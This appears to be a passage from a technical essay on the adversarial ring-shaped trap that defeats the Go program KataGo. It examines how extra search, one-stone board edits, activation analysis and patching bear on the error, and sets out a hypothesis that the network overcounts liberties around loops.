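To separate judgement from these other influences, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on fixed positions. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1600 visits and, in each, found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. He picked positions with a clear difference between right and wrong moves, because in many others a player can postpone the decision with a threat that demands an answer. The team then raised the number of visits and recorded which move KataGo ranked first. They counted a move as inconclusive if it only delayed the decision.

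They did the same for six more positions where the capture came only three moves after the deciding move. The table gives the results for both sets.

| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six three-move traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

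The zeros in the first row are there because the team only used games in which KataGo had gone wrong at 1600 visits. Search is partly random, so repeating it might have corrected a few mistakes. But the number of correct moves keeps rising up to 500,000 visits, which repetition alone would not produce. At 500,000 visits, KataGo still failed only one three-move trap. It failed that one again at one million visits but found the right move at 2.5 million. In these positions, more search does improve KataGo's judgement, though it takes a large but feasible amount of computation.

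These positions are also relatively easy. The adversary that created them had trained only against victims using up to 256 visits, so its training had never required traps that a deep search would miss. The final adversary had trained against victims using up to 131,072 visits.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the final adversary's traps are better hidden than the earlier adversary's. They measured moves-to-capture, the number of moves from the victim's last chance to save the ring until the capture. They assumed that the adversary captures as fast as possible, and they included any delaying moves the victim actually played. They sampled 25 games that the earlier adversary had won against KataGo at 1600 visits and 25 that the final adversary had won at ten million. In each game, Pelrine looked for the last move with which KataGo could have won.

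The gap averaged 6.36 moves in the games at 1600 visits and 8.36 in those at ten million. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the two groups were alike. Six of the games at 1600 visits had a gap of only three moves, while none of those at ten million had a gap shorter than five. Two extra moves matter because each additional move the search has to get right multiplies the number of visits it needs.

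Some of the difference probably comes from the adversary's additional training, which would have taught it to set deeper traps in response to deeper search. Selection bias may also contribute, because the sample includes only games that the adversary won, and a search of ten million visits would exclude the shallow traps by catching them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that it cannot be substantial, because the adversary wins about three-quarters of its games at that setting. It may matter more than they allow. If the lost quarter contained exactly the shortest traps, their absence alone would raise the average by roughly one move, or half the observed difference. That is an extreme case, since the adversary also loses games through its own blunders.

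Traps can also be too deep for any practical amount of search to detect. The team took five positions from random games that the final adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. Given one billion visits to find a correct move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. It had lost the original games by 97.5 to 189.5 points.

One billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, and millions of times what Wang and colleagues estimate the 2022 network needs for superhuman play. The five positions show that search does not reliably fix the weakness, even though it makes the attack harder. They come from games in which a million visits had already failed, so they do not measure how often KataGo would lose at a billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that extra search is a useful defence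 but is unlikely to solve the problem by itself without revolutionary progress in hardware.

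## Changing one stone: tests on the board and inside the network

The groups that KataGo loses to this attack are rings, but they are also large, have few liberties and contain enemy stones, and many sit among ko fights and loose stones. Any of these features, rather than the ring shape, might mislead the network. This is plausible because at one stage of its training the adversary won by capturing large groups that were mostly not rings. Winning more games would not rule it out.

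A minimal pair is two positions that match in everything that matters to the game (who is ahead, which groups are safe, how many liberties each has, where the best move is) but differ in one property, here whether the ring is closed. If the network's evaluation changes sharply between them, the shared features cannot be the reason.

### How one stone can open a ring

Changing one stone can open a ring without changing the fight around it. In the six-by-six example from the first section, Black's 20-stone ring has 12 liberties left, all inside. Replacing the black stone at one corner of the ring with a white stone opens it in this way.

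The corner stone had no empty point beside it, so Black still has 12 liberties. The other 19 black stones still form one group, because they connect around the rest of the loop. The white block in the centre is still shut in, since the new white stone touches the inside only diagonally. Black's group is in as much danger as before, but it now has two ends.

This works only on a ring, because removing a stone from the middle of a line splits the line into two groups, each with its own liberties, and that greatly changes the fight.

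### Wu's edits

Wu made changes of this kind by hand. Across many positions in which the adversary had misled KataGo, he found that breaking the ring removed the misjudgement, even if the group inside remained surrounded. He illustrated this with three cases. In case A, a group surrounds some enemy stones and links back to itself, and KataGo consistently misjudges positions like this. In cases B and C, the enemy stones are just as surrounded but the surrounding group does not link back to itself, and KataGo has no trouble with such positions. The liberties in his drawings lie mostly outside the ring, but he reports the same result when the ring shares most of its liberties with the stones inside.

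Wu was commenting on a post whose author doubted that a fault in counting liberties around a ring could fully explain the weakness, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if KataGo copes with inside liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, the difference must be due to the ring.

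In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, writing under his Go forum username lightvector, ruled out two other explanations. He wrote that large capturing races and ko fights can both be hard for Go programs, but neither causes this failure. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. He had noticed the fault in other programs a couple of years earlier, before anyone trained an opponent to exploit it.

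Wu knows KataGo very well, and he looked at many positions. But he reported the results in forum comments without listing the positions or the size of each change, so readers can't tell from the comments how often an edit failed to help.

### Four matched pairs

Wang and colleagues made a smaller set of pairs and described how they made each one. They allowed only three kinds of change: changing the colour of one stone, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones, or moving one stone by one point.

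| Pair | Where the position comes from | What the change does | The ring's true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Made by the team, with few moves left to play | Two stones swap colours and break the ring | Dead |
| Real game | A game between a team member and KataGo | One stone swaps colour and breaks the ring | Dead |
| Living ring | Adapted from a game against the adversary | One stone moves and leaves the ring incomplete | Alive |
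| Control | Same game as the living ring | The latest move shifts, but the near-ring is broken on both boards | Not a ring |

In the hand-built pair, the change doesn't affect the score, any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves. In the real-game pair, it shifts the score by at most one point, too little to affect who is winning. Yet many KataGo checkpoints evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently. The team switched off the search for these tests, so the difference comes from the network alone.

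Size, shortage of liberties and enemy stones inside the group therefore cannot explain the error by themselves, because both boards have them. One remaining explanation is that the network may have learned to treat an enemy stone in a group's wall as a sign of weakness. Breaking a ring adds such a stone, so the network would then rate the group lower for a local reason unrelated to the loop. Breaking the same ring at many different points, some of them far from any fighting, would test this. If the evaluation recovers wherever the ring is broken, the loop is responsible. Wu's edits on many positions suggest that it is, but the two pairs with a dead ring are too few to show it.

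### Rings with one stone missing

A ring can also be open because one of its points is empty rather than occupied by an enemy stone. Wang and colleagues believe that KataGo's network probably treats such a near-ring as closed. In their example, the annotated game from the previous section, Black's ring was one stone short of complete when the adversary played its decisive move 189, but KataGo still misjudged it.

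Good players often treat two stones as connected when the opponent cannot separate them, even if the point between them is empty. A network that learned connection from the results of games would plausibly do the same, and would then treat the last gap in a ring as connected too. If so, the error does not require a ring that is closed by the rulebook's definition of a group.

Removing a stone from the ring may leave the network's error in place, while replacing it with an enemy stone corrects the error. Someone who tests only removal could wrongly conclude that the ring does not matter.

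### Nine checkpoints on one board

The pairs show what the network reacts to but not where in the network the reaction happens. To try to locate it, Wang and colleagues recorded activations, the numbers a network computes from the board on the way to its final outputs. Each layer of the 2022 KataGo network has 256 channels of 19 by 19 numbers, or 92,416 activations.

The team compared nine checkpoints: the 2022 network, four earlier ones and four later ones, spaced about 255 million training steps apart. The last two, numbered 559 and 580, had trained on some games that began from ring positions, and they evaluated some of those positions better. The other two later checkpoints had received only ordinary training.

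Any further training changes a network, so a difference between checkpoint 580 and the 2022 network would not by itself show an effect of training on rings. Checkpoint 455 provides a comparison, because it comes about 1.02 billion steps before the 2022 network and checkpoint 580 comes about 1.02 billion steps after it. Checkpoints 468 and 559 are similarly matched, at about 0.76 billion steps before and after. If ordinary training were the cause, the earlier checkpoint in each pair should differ from the 2022 network about as much as the later one. But the two checkpoints trained on rings differed from it substantially more than any of the others.

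Activations grow larger towards the end of the network, which by itself would make late differences look bigger. The team corrected for this by dividing, at each layer:

D = (largest difference between the checkpoint and the 2022 network) / (largest activation in the 2022 network).

D stayed small for every checkpoint up to about layer 11. After that, checkpoint 580 began to diverge from the rest, and the gap became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22.

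Because D depends on the largest single difference among 92,416 numbers, one unusual point on the board could determine its value. The team repeated the analysis using the average difference over each whole channel. A change of 10 at one point moves a channel's average by less than 0.03, while a change of 1 at every point moves it by 1, so this version responds mainly to shifts that cover much of the board. The results were similar, with the checkpoints staying close to one another until about layer 21, where both ring-trained ones diverged from the rest.

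Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the misjudgement happens in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. The curves are weaker evidence for that than they look, because they show where training changed the network, which may not be where the error began. An early layer could still produce a bad estimate of the ring's safety, and the retrained network could have learned to correct it in later layers.

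The curves also describe only one board, the closed one from the real-game pair. Without the same curves for an ordinary position, they cannot show that the late changes are specific to rings. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training a language model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations, from which a researcher can work out the subject. Differences after training can therefore reflect the training material as well as any new skill. This is less of a concern for KataGo, because almost all of its games were still ordinary self-play.

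### Two channels at layer 26

The team next compared individual channels in the 2022 network and checkpoint 580. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, most clearly the two they label M4 and K15. At layer 25, the two networks' activations were still fairly similar. Some channels in early layers also differed across the whole board, but the overall differences in those layers were small.

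Then they kept the network fixed and changed the board, comparing the 2022 network's activations on the closed and broken boards of the real-game pair. The same channels stood out. They also stood out in the hand-built pair, but with the sign reversed. The team traced the reversal to which player was to move. In the living-ring pair the difference was fainter but still clear. In the control pair, where the ring was broken on both boards, M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual.

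Changing the network's training while keeping the board fixed picks out the same two channels as changing one stone while keeping the network fixed. If each comparison had picked two of the 256 channels at random, the pairs would have matched about once in 32,640 tries. The control also rules out the possibility that these channels simply react to any stone that moves.

Besides coincidence, another possible explanation is that M4 and K15 might carry the network's overall evaluation of the game. In the first two pairs, breaking the ring changes that evaluation dramatically, so any channel that records who is winning would change too. Retraining that corrects the evaluation would also change such a channel. A difference that covers the whole board fits this explanation, because the evaluation applies to the whole board and KataGo's global pooling sends board-wide averages to every point. The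 change of sign also fits if the channel records the prospects of whichever player is to move.

The two remaining pairs do not help decide between these readings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the living-ring difference is faint because that group is safe whether or not the ring misleads the network. But if the group is safe on both boards, the network's verdict on the game probably changes little, so a channel that tracks the verdict would also show only a faint difference. A third possible explanation is that the network already treats the incomplete ring as nearly closed. In the control pair, neither the ring nor the state of the game changes, so neither kind of channel should change much.

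The tests lack a pair of boards that have different verdicts but no ring, such as a pair where an ordinary group lives on one board and dies on the other. If M4 and K15 respond just as strongly to that pair, they have no special connection with rings. A board on which a player loses a ring but is far enough ahead to win anyway would be equally useful, because it would separate the ring's fate from the result of the game.

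Wang and colleagues say that the two channels in layer 26 "may not be the root cause of the problem", because the checkpoints first diverge in earlier layers, though these channels seem to be the most strongly affected. They suggest investigating the channels further and perhaps intervening there.

### Changing the network's numbers

Even a channel that tracked rings perfectly might play no part in the error, because networks can hold information that does not affect their outputs. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play noughts and crosses and gave them boards that could never arise in a legal game. Simple classifiers using the models' activations separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models still produced ordinary moves for the illegal boards.

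To find out whether a channel matters, a researcher has to change it and see how the output changes. The usual method is activation patching, which copies activations from the network's run on one board into its run on another. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, bases its methods on the same principle, that correlation alone cannot establish what a representation does.

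During an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Haoxing Du used patching to study ladders in a Go network. The ladder is one of the first tactics that beginners learn. A group under attack has one move that might save it, and the attacker has one move that keeps up the threat. The same situation then repeats one step further along a diagonal, often dozens of times. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board, the attacker captures the whole group. If it runs into one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes. One distant stone can therefore decide whether the attacker should start the ladder.

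KataGo uses ordinary code to determine whether a ladder works, so Du studied Leela Zero, which has to work it out from the stones. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks of 256 channels, like the 2022 KataGo network. Du used 50 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. The typical probability that Leela Zero's policy head gave to the move that continues the ladder fell from 39.7% without the breaker to 3.4% with it.

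One patch works like this:

1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save its activations.
2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but overwrite one chosen part, such as a single channel, with the saved numbers.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read off the probability of the ladder move.

Du scored each patch by how much of the gap between the two boards it closed:

effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without),

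where L is the logarithm of the probability. The averages were −0.925 without the breaker and −3.375 with it. A patch that brings L to −2.15 closes half the gap and scores 50%. A patch in an irrelevant place scores zero, however much the channel's own numbers differ between the boards.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had the largest effect, 79.9%, enough to lower the typical probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next best channel had an effect of 15.7%. The patch replaced only 1,805 numbers, all near the start of the network, about as early as information about the breaker could have arrived.

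That result is relevant to layer 26. Leela Zero's layers before about layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, meaning an effect that does not pass through other layers, while later layers had more. A researcher looking only for the parts closest to the output would have picked the late layers and missed the channel where the judgement first forms. KataGo may not process rings in the same way, but late activity in M4 and K15 is compatible with a much earlier error.

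When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder remained, the policy head's output changed completely but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel seems to register a stone in the relevant direction and is not itself a ladder detector. Other parts of the network determine whether the stone matters. Ladders running in the other three diagonal directions appear to have their own channels. If the network handles rings in a similar way, two channels found on a handful of boards may not be the ones that matter for a ring of another shape or in another corner.

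Finding the channel also did not explain how the network computes it. Du traced 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form it, but together they recovered only about 40% of its effect.

### What a test on rings would involve

An equivalent experiment for KataGo would start with many more than four pairs of boards, varying the dead ring's size, its location and the point where it is broken. The experimenter would run the 2022 network on a closed board, overwrite M4 and K15 at layer 26 with their values from the broken board, and read the value head's forecast. As a made-up example, suppose the network gives the ring's owner a 97% chance of winning on the closed board and 5% on the broken one. If the patch lowers the forecast to 51%, the two channels account for half of the error. If the forecast stays at 97%, they are only a by-product of the error.

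The test should also include the ownership head. If the patch changes the predicted owner of the ring's points and leaves other groups alone, the channels carry information about the ring. If it changes only the predicted winner, they probably carry information about who is winning the game. Copying in the opposite direction would add a harder check, since it should make the network predict that a broken, doomed group is safe.

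To find where the error begins, the experimenter would repeat this for each channel at each layer. Patching a whole layer would not locate the error, because everything after it would then run exactly as it does on the broken board. Testing 40 blocks of 256 channels takes 10,240 evaluations per pair, about as many as KataGo makes in two or three moves at 4096 visits, so computing power is no obstacle. But an error spread over many channels would not show up in single patches, so the experimenter would have to patch combinations of channels.

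Earlier research found that the choice of replacement values can change the conclusion, so *The Weight of Silence* used six kinds of intervention. For rings, the obvious comparisons are values from an unrelated board, values from a control pair that was never closed, and the same patch applied to randomly chosen channels. If those correct the forecast just as well, the original patch has merely disrupted the network.

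Nobody appears to have published such a test. The same group's next paper on KataGo, by Tseng and colleagues, concentrates on defences against the attack. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) measures how much particular combinations of stones contribute to a Go value network's evaluation. Professional players recognised some of these combinations and found others baffling. The method might suit rings, since the last stone of a ring matters only when all the others are there, but the published examples are small local shapes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), another study of a chess network, reviews research of this kind and lists several projects on chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, but only Du's on Go.

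Du had not looked at the ring attack. In the discussion where Wu described his edits, Du said that a group of trainees at Redwood had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting. Du still thought that a rough idea of why the attack works was probably "not that hard to get".

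## How a network might count liberties, and why a ring would break the count

Wu suspects that the attack works because the network judges a group by passing a running count of liberties along its stones. On a ring, the count would come back to where it started and the network would add it in again. Nobody has found such a count inside KataGo, so the case for it is indirect.

### What the network has to estimate

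KataGo's network is trained to predict things such as the next move and the winner, not to count liberties, which matter only as far as they help with those predictions. A group's fighting liberties are more useful for this than its literal ones. In Wu's example, a group has two liberties, an eye and an outside point where an attacking stone would be in atari. The attacker needs one move to connect, a second to fill the outside point and a third to fill the eye, so the group has three fighting liberties.

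The number can also depend on the fight. In another of Wu's examples, a group has four fighting liberties against one opposing group and six against another, because two of the liberties or preparatory moves count in only one of the races. If there is a ko, no whole number is right, since the length of the race depends on who wins the ko. Wu therefore expects a network to learn many rules of thumb that work nearly all the time, rather than an exact procedure like the one in the first section. Eyes are easier to estimate because a player only has to count up to two of them.

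KataGo's network receives input maps that mark the groups with one, two or three liberties. Ordinary code computes these maps, so they are correct for a ring as well. When a ring is down to three liberties, every stone in it is marked as part of a three-liberty group, including the stones on the far side.

In the last stage of an attack, the network has the exact liberty count and still misjudges the ring. One possible reason is that a low count is weak evidence of danger. A group with two single-point eyes and no other liberties has exactly two liberties, and the opponent can never capture it. The network therefore has to learn to disregard the mark for two liberties when a group has two eyes. If it wrongly detects a second eye, it will disregard the mark even when the group is about to die. The mark for a single liberty is stronger evidence of danger, because the opponent can capture such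 a group at once. That would fit with KataGo's forecast often collapsing just one move before the capture, although even a short search would also find a capture that close.

Wu's paper on KataGo also lists two maps of pass-alive areas among the network's inputs. These maps don't reliably show which groups are safe either, because most healthy groups in the middle of a game aren't pass-alive. The liberty maps only mark groups with three or fewer liberties, when it is often too late to defend them.

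### Networks that lost count before

Leela Zero, which receives no liberty counts as input, had trouble counting liberties years before the attack on KataGo. In *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, a forum thread from March 2019, Pippen asked whether a move that Leela Zero rates above 80% must be playable. Wu replied that networks of the usual design count liberties easily on small groups but have difficulty with large ones, often those with many arms, like a sea urchin. When he supplied the counts as inputs, the blind spots for shortages of liberties disappeared entirely, as far as he could tell.

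Entry 877 in Leela Zero's public list of bug reports contains positions where the network fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that a certain move would put it there. Wang and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in their survey of known weaknesses. A program misses a capture on the next move, typically of a very large group in a slightly unusual situation that an intermediate human would judge correctly. They credit KataGo's liberty inputs with reducing the problem, but the inputs evidently did not remove it, since the adversary at one stage won mostly by capturing large groups that were not rings.

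At the time, Bill Spight, in the thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, blamed a lack of local reading skill. If an urgent position never came up in training, or if both copies of the program misplayed it in self-play, the program would not learn that it was urgent. This explains blind spots in general but not why large groups are especially prone to them. A poster in *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) recalled a more specific idea from when the commercial program Zen first added neural networks. People had suggested that Zen misjudged big groups because a group's two eyes were further apart than the network had layers, so information about one eye never reached the other end of the group.

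Wu had tested this directly in 2018, in experiments he published under the name lightvector. He took a position in which the opponent destroys one of a group's two eyes and the group has to make another elsewhere. A small network found the saving move when it was nearby but missed it when it was too far along the group. He then added a layer, which he calls chain pooling, that takes the maximum of a channel over all the stones of a connected group in a single step. With this layer, the network found the move at any distance, as long as the stones were solidly connected. It also did better in large capturing races.

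The improvement in these positions did not make the program stronger. With one chain-pooling block, the network predicted human moves slightly worse and won 292 of 600 games against the old version. Wu guessed that such positions might be too rare to matter, or that the new layer made the rest of the network fit less well. He had more success with dilated convolutions, which read points two or three apart instead of adjacent ones. They helped in the same positions without hurting the predictions, but were noticeably slower.

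The 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks, and an ordinary KataGo block contains two convolutions. That is enough depth to carry information along most groups on a board. In a ring of 20 stones, no stone is more than ten links from any other, so a shortage of layers is a poor explanation for the network's trouble with such a ring.

### Passing a count from stone to stone

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, with each point passing numbers to its neighbours at every layer. He thinks a network could easily learn to use a few channels to carry liberty counts along each group. For example, a stone in a row running east to west might have one liberty of its own, to the north. If it receives a count of three from the east, it passes four to the west. If it receives a count of one from the west, it passes two to the east. It passes nothing to neighbouring points that hold enemy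 stones.

Wu describes the scheme only in words. The simplest exact version gives each stone i its own share of the liberties, l(i), with every shared liberty going to just one of the stones it touches. Let m(i→j, t) be the count that passes from stone i to its neighbour j after t steps, starting from zero. Then

m(i→j, t+1) = l(i) + the sum of m(k→i, t) over all neighbours k of i except j.

The network's estimate for the whole group, as it stands at stone i, is

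L(i, t) = l(i) + the sum of m(k→i, t) over all neighbours k of i.

Without the exception for j, two neighbouring stones would pass the same liberties back and forth, and the total would grow at every step, even in a group of two.

A three-by-three convolution can carry out this rule with four channels per colour, one for each direction from which a count can arrive. To update a stone's channel for counts from the east, the layer adds the eastern neighbour's own liberties to the counts that neighbour has received from the north, east and south. It leaves out the neighbour's count from the west because that count came from the stone being updated. One further operation sets the channel to zero wherever the group has no stone.

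Assigning each shared liberty to one stone can require some knowledge of how the group connects. An empty point between two black stones is one liberty if the stones belong to the same group, and one liberty for each group if they do not. Which case applies may depend on stones far away, so a real network would probably get the starting values l(i) approximately right at best.

Some of the evidence that information moves this way comes from an exchange in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, on the same Go forum. RobertJasiek asked Wu how he could know what the network had learned about groups without taking it apart. Wu answered that it was definitely not proven, but that he had trained many small networks of different depths and looked at their ownership maps on large groups. The maps showed how far information about one or two eyes had spread along a group. Beyond a certain distance, the networks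 no longer predicted that stones in the same group were definitely alive. This is good evidence that information passes along the stones step by step, but it doesn't show that the network adds that information up.

### A line and a ring

Suppose that a straight line of 19 stones has five liberties. A stone at one end takes the longest to reach the right total, because the count from the far end has to cross 18 links. After one step its estimate includes its neighbour's share of the liberties, after two steps the next stone's share, and after 18 steps every stone's share. More steps change nothing, because the stone at the far end has no neighbour beyond it and keeps passing on only its own share. In the same way, every stone in a branching group without loops has the exact total once the number of steps reaches the length of the longest path.

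Now take the 20-stone ring on the border of a six-by-six square. It had 12 liberties, all inside. If White fills seven of those points, five are left. No stone on the ring is an end, so every message always has something arriving behind it. After t steps, a stone has received the shares of the previous t stones from each direction. Twenty steps bring one full lap from each side, or 5 + 5. Forty steps bring two laps from each side, so the estimate is

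L(i, 40) = 10 + 10 + l(i) = 20 + l(i).

The count has gone round the ring four times, so a group with five liberties appears to have at least 20.

| Steps | Line of 19 stones, five liberties (estimate at one end) | Ring of 20 stones, five liberties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 5, plus the opposite stone's share again |
| 20 | 5 | 10, plus the stone's own share |
| 40 | 5 | 20, plus the stone's own share |
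| 80 | 5 | 40, plus the stone's own share |

After t steps of the rule, the average estimate for a ring of n stones is the true number of liberties multiplied by (2t + 1)/n. Forty steps would correspond to one step per block in the 2022 network, and 80 to one step per convolution.

The ring's count is almost right after ten steps, but a network that stopped there would miscount the line, which needs 18. After 18 steps, the ring's count averages 9.25 liberties, nearly double the true number. No fixed number of steps suits both shapes, and choosing the number separately for each group would require the network to have already identified which groups are rings.

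The network would still overcount the ring's liberties if the rule were inexact. Suppose each stone passes on only 95% of the count it receives, and the five liberties are spread evenly. After 40 steps, the estimate is about 9.0 for a stone on the ring, but only about 3.4 for the stone at the end of the line, because the count fades along the way.

Taken literally, though, the formula would badly overcount the liberties of many ordinary groups. Four stones in a tight square form a loop, and such squares are common in Go. In a solid two-by-three block the count would grow exponentially, because a message arriving at a middle stone leaves along two links and both copies keep circulating. A network that used this rule without correction would overrate solid clumps far more than rings, which KataGo does not do.

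A local correction would be enough for clumps. Whenever four stones of one colour fill a two-by-two square, the network could ignore the link along its lower side. In any group without holes, this leaves exactly one route between any two stones, so the count is exact again. A similar rule for three-by-three areas would handle the eight stones around a one-point eye. Whether KataGo uses such rules is unknown, but they show that small loops are a much easier problem. Wu argues more generally that a few layers together can recognise a small loop, that such loops are extremely common in training, and that the network has to learn them anyway to detect eyes.

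The network has no such shortcut for large rings, because they come in too many shapes and sizes to recognise one by one. To count correctly, it would have to label each message with where its liberties came from, or which stones it has already passed. These labels, the equivalent of the beginner's marks, would take up more channels and be harder to learn. Wu presumes that the benefit would not justify this while large rings are so rare in the training games.

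### Counting eyes

In a shorter version posted as lightvector, Wu describes the learned method as a walk along the group in every direction, which never ends if the group forms a ring. The walk counts both eyes and liberties, and the network treats the group as safe if the total is two eyes or many more liberties than the neighbouring groups have.

With eyes, a single repeated count can lose the group. Suppose the 20-stone ring has one eye, which belongs to one of its stones. A stone d links away counts the eye first after d steps, and again after 20 − d steps, when the signal arrives from the other direction. By step 20, every stone in the ring has an estimate of at least two. A network that counts two eyes has no reason to defend the ring, although one eye is not enough to keep it alive.

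Wu recommends starting with eyes when looking for this mechanism inside a network. Eyes are more clearly defined than fighting liberties, and the network only needs to distinguish between zero, one, and two or more. The effect of an overcount is also clearer, because groups with two, three, four or five eyes almost always live, so a network that counts too many eyes should always predict life. A very large liberty count doesn't settle whether a group lives, since a large group with no eyes will die however many liberties it has if all the surrounding groups have two eyes. The network therefore learns little from its training games about what to predict when its liberty count is impossibly high, and different networks may respond differently. Wu reports that in all his experiments the misjudgement looked the same for eyes as for liberties.

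Overcounting eyes cannot be the whole explanation, because a ring with no eyes would still have a count of zero however many times the network counted around it. In the six-by-six example, White's stones inside the ring may prevent any eye from forming. For such a ring, the network would have to overcount either liberties or half-formed eyes that it treats as fractions of an eye.

A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it connect only through the eye itself, so the opponent can threaten part of the group and force the owner to fill the space. On a ring, the same stones also connect the long way round, so that threat may no longer work. Go players call a group that lives on two such eyes a two-headed dragon. As lightvector points out, many of the few large rings in normal games are alive because of this. A network that overcounts their eyes would predict the right result by a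 wrong method, so training on that result would not correct the method.

### The same error in other calculations

This kind of double counting can also occur in belief propagation, a method for combining uncertain evidence. Each unknown quantity is a node in a graph, linked to the nodes it directly affects or depends on. Each node repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence so far. As *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains, a node leaves out of each message whatever came from the neighbour receiving the message, so that information isn't sent straight back. The exception for j in the liberty formula serves the same purpose. Belief propagation gives exact answers on a graph without loops, but if the graph has loops, messages return to the node they started from and the same evidence is counted several times.

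Belief propagation still often works on networks with loops. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 1999) compared the method's results with exact ones on four kinds of network, two of them from real applications. The calculations often converged, and when they did, the answers were good approximations. On QMR, one of the real networks, the results oscillated and bore no obvious relation to the correct answers, and simple ways of stopping the oscillation led to wrong results.

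These findings only partly apply to Go. Messages in belief propagation are normally probabilities, which cannot exceed one, so repeated evidence may still settle at a reasonable value. A liberty count has no such limit and rises with every lap around the ring. Real networks restrict the size of their numbers, so KataGo's estimate might level off. But once a group appears to have 20 liberties, further overcounting hardly matters.

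The other relevant result concerns whether a network could detect the ring without passing messages. In their 1969 book on perceptrons, an early type of neural network, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a detector that adds up scores from small patches of a picture and compares the sum with a threshold cannot tell whether a shape is connected. A shape made from three long horizontal bars shows why. At the left end, a short link joins either the top and middle bars or the middle and bottom bars, and at the right end another link joins one of those pairs. The shape is connected only if the two links join different pairs.

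When both links are at the top, the bottom bar is separate and the sum is below the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the shape, so it must raise the sum above the threshold, and the same is true of moving only the right link down. No patch is large enough to include both ends, so the two changes add up. Moving both links down must therefore raise the sum even further, and the detector outputs "connected" even though the top bar is now separate.

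KataGo's network is not limited in this way, because its many layers can pass information along the bars. The result does apply to global pooling, which the network could use as a shortcut. Averaging an early channel over the whole board amounts to adding up scores from small patches, so a single such average cannot show whether stones connect.

Local counts can be combined to give some information about loops. For the stones of one colour, the number of stones, minus the number of links between neighbours, plus the number of solid two-by-two squares, equals the number of groups minus the number of holes in them. The closed ring gives 20 − 20 + 0 = 0. Replacing one corner with an enemy stone gives 19 − 18 + 0 = 1. Global pooling could compute this total, so in principle the network could detect that a hole has closed somewhere. But every solidly enclosed eye also counts as a hole, and every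 separate group adds one to the total, so the network could not tell from the total for a full board which group has become a ring, let alone how many liberties it has.

### What the hypothesis predicts

The most direct prediction of repeated counting is that breaking the loop anywhere should correct the network's judgement. The edited boards from the previous section provide limited support for this. Testing other predictions that follow from the arithmetic would help separate repeated counting from other reasons a network might misjudge rings.

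One prediction is that a deeper network, which can take more steps, should give a higher liberty estimate for the same ring. Wu's main training run used networks with 6, 10, 15 and finally 20 blocks. At one step per block, a 6-block network would cover only 13 of the ring's 20 stones and tend to undercount its liberties. A 20-block network would count them about twice, and the 40-block network of 2022 about four times. The real numbers could be quite different, because nobody knows how many steps the network takes in each block. But if very shallow networks overrate large rings as confidently as deep ones do, something other than repeated laps must be responsible.

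Another test would add liberties one at a time. Each extra liberty should raise the network's internal estimate by about one on a broken ring, and by about four on the closed ring after 40 steps. This difference should appear indirectly in the ownership map, where the predicted safety of the closed ring should climb much faster. The test would need positions where the group's fate is in doubt, because the prediction cannot rise much once it is already close to certain survival.

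A network that combines information differently should also behave differently. Chain pooling, as Wu tried it, takes the maximum over the whole group, which stays the same however often a number is repeated. A version that added each stone's share once would count liberties correctly for both rings and lines, provided the shares were right. If a network had such a layer and learned to rely on it, rings should no longer have a special effect. If it still misjudged them, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

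In KataGo, the values in the channels that carry the count should keep rising from layer to layer on a closed ring and level off on a broken one. If the count moves one stone per layer, it starts its second lap of a 20-stone ring at about layer 21, where Wang and colleagues saw the ring-trained networks diverge. This match is weak evidence, because the rate of one stone per layer is a guess.

The two channels that stood out in the analysis, M4 and K15, changed across the entire board. A running liberty count should appear almost only on the stones of the group, so these channels do not look like one.

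### How much confidence it deserves

Wu is more than 70% confident in the broad claim that the weakness comes mainly from how convolutional networks carry information, together with the scarcity of large rings in the training games. That claim could hold even if the network passes counts somewhat differently, so his estimate does not commit him to a formula like the one above.

The details of this account are uncertain. Every layer learns its own weights, so the network need not apply the same rule 40 or 80 times. Some layers might pass the count on while others do something unrelated. Leela Zero's mistakes with sea-urchin shapes also suggest that networks count badly even on large groups without loops, where the simple rule would be exact. KataGo probably learned something less tidy than a sum of messages. A colleague of Wu's looked briefly at activations inside a KataGo network, but the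 work is unpublished. In the discussion with RobertJasiek, Wu conceded that the mechanical details are missing and that much of his account is interpretation from the outside.

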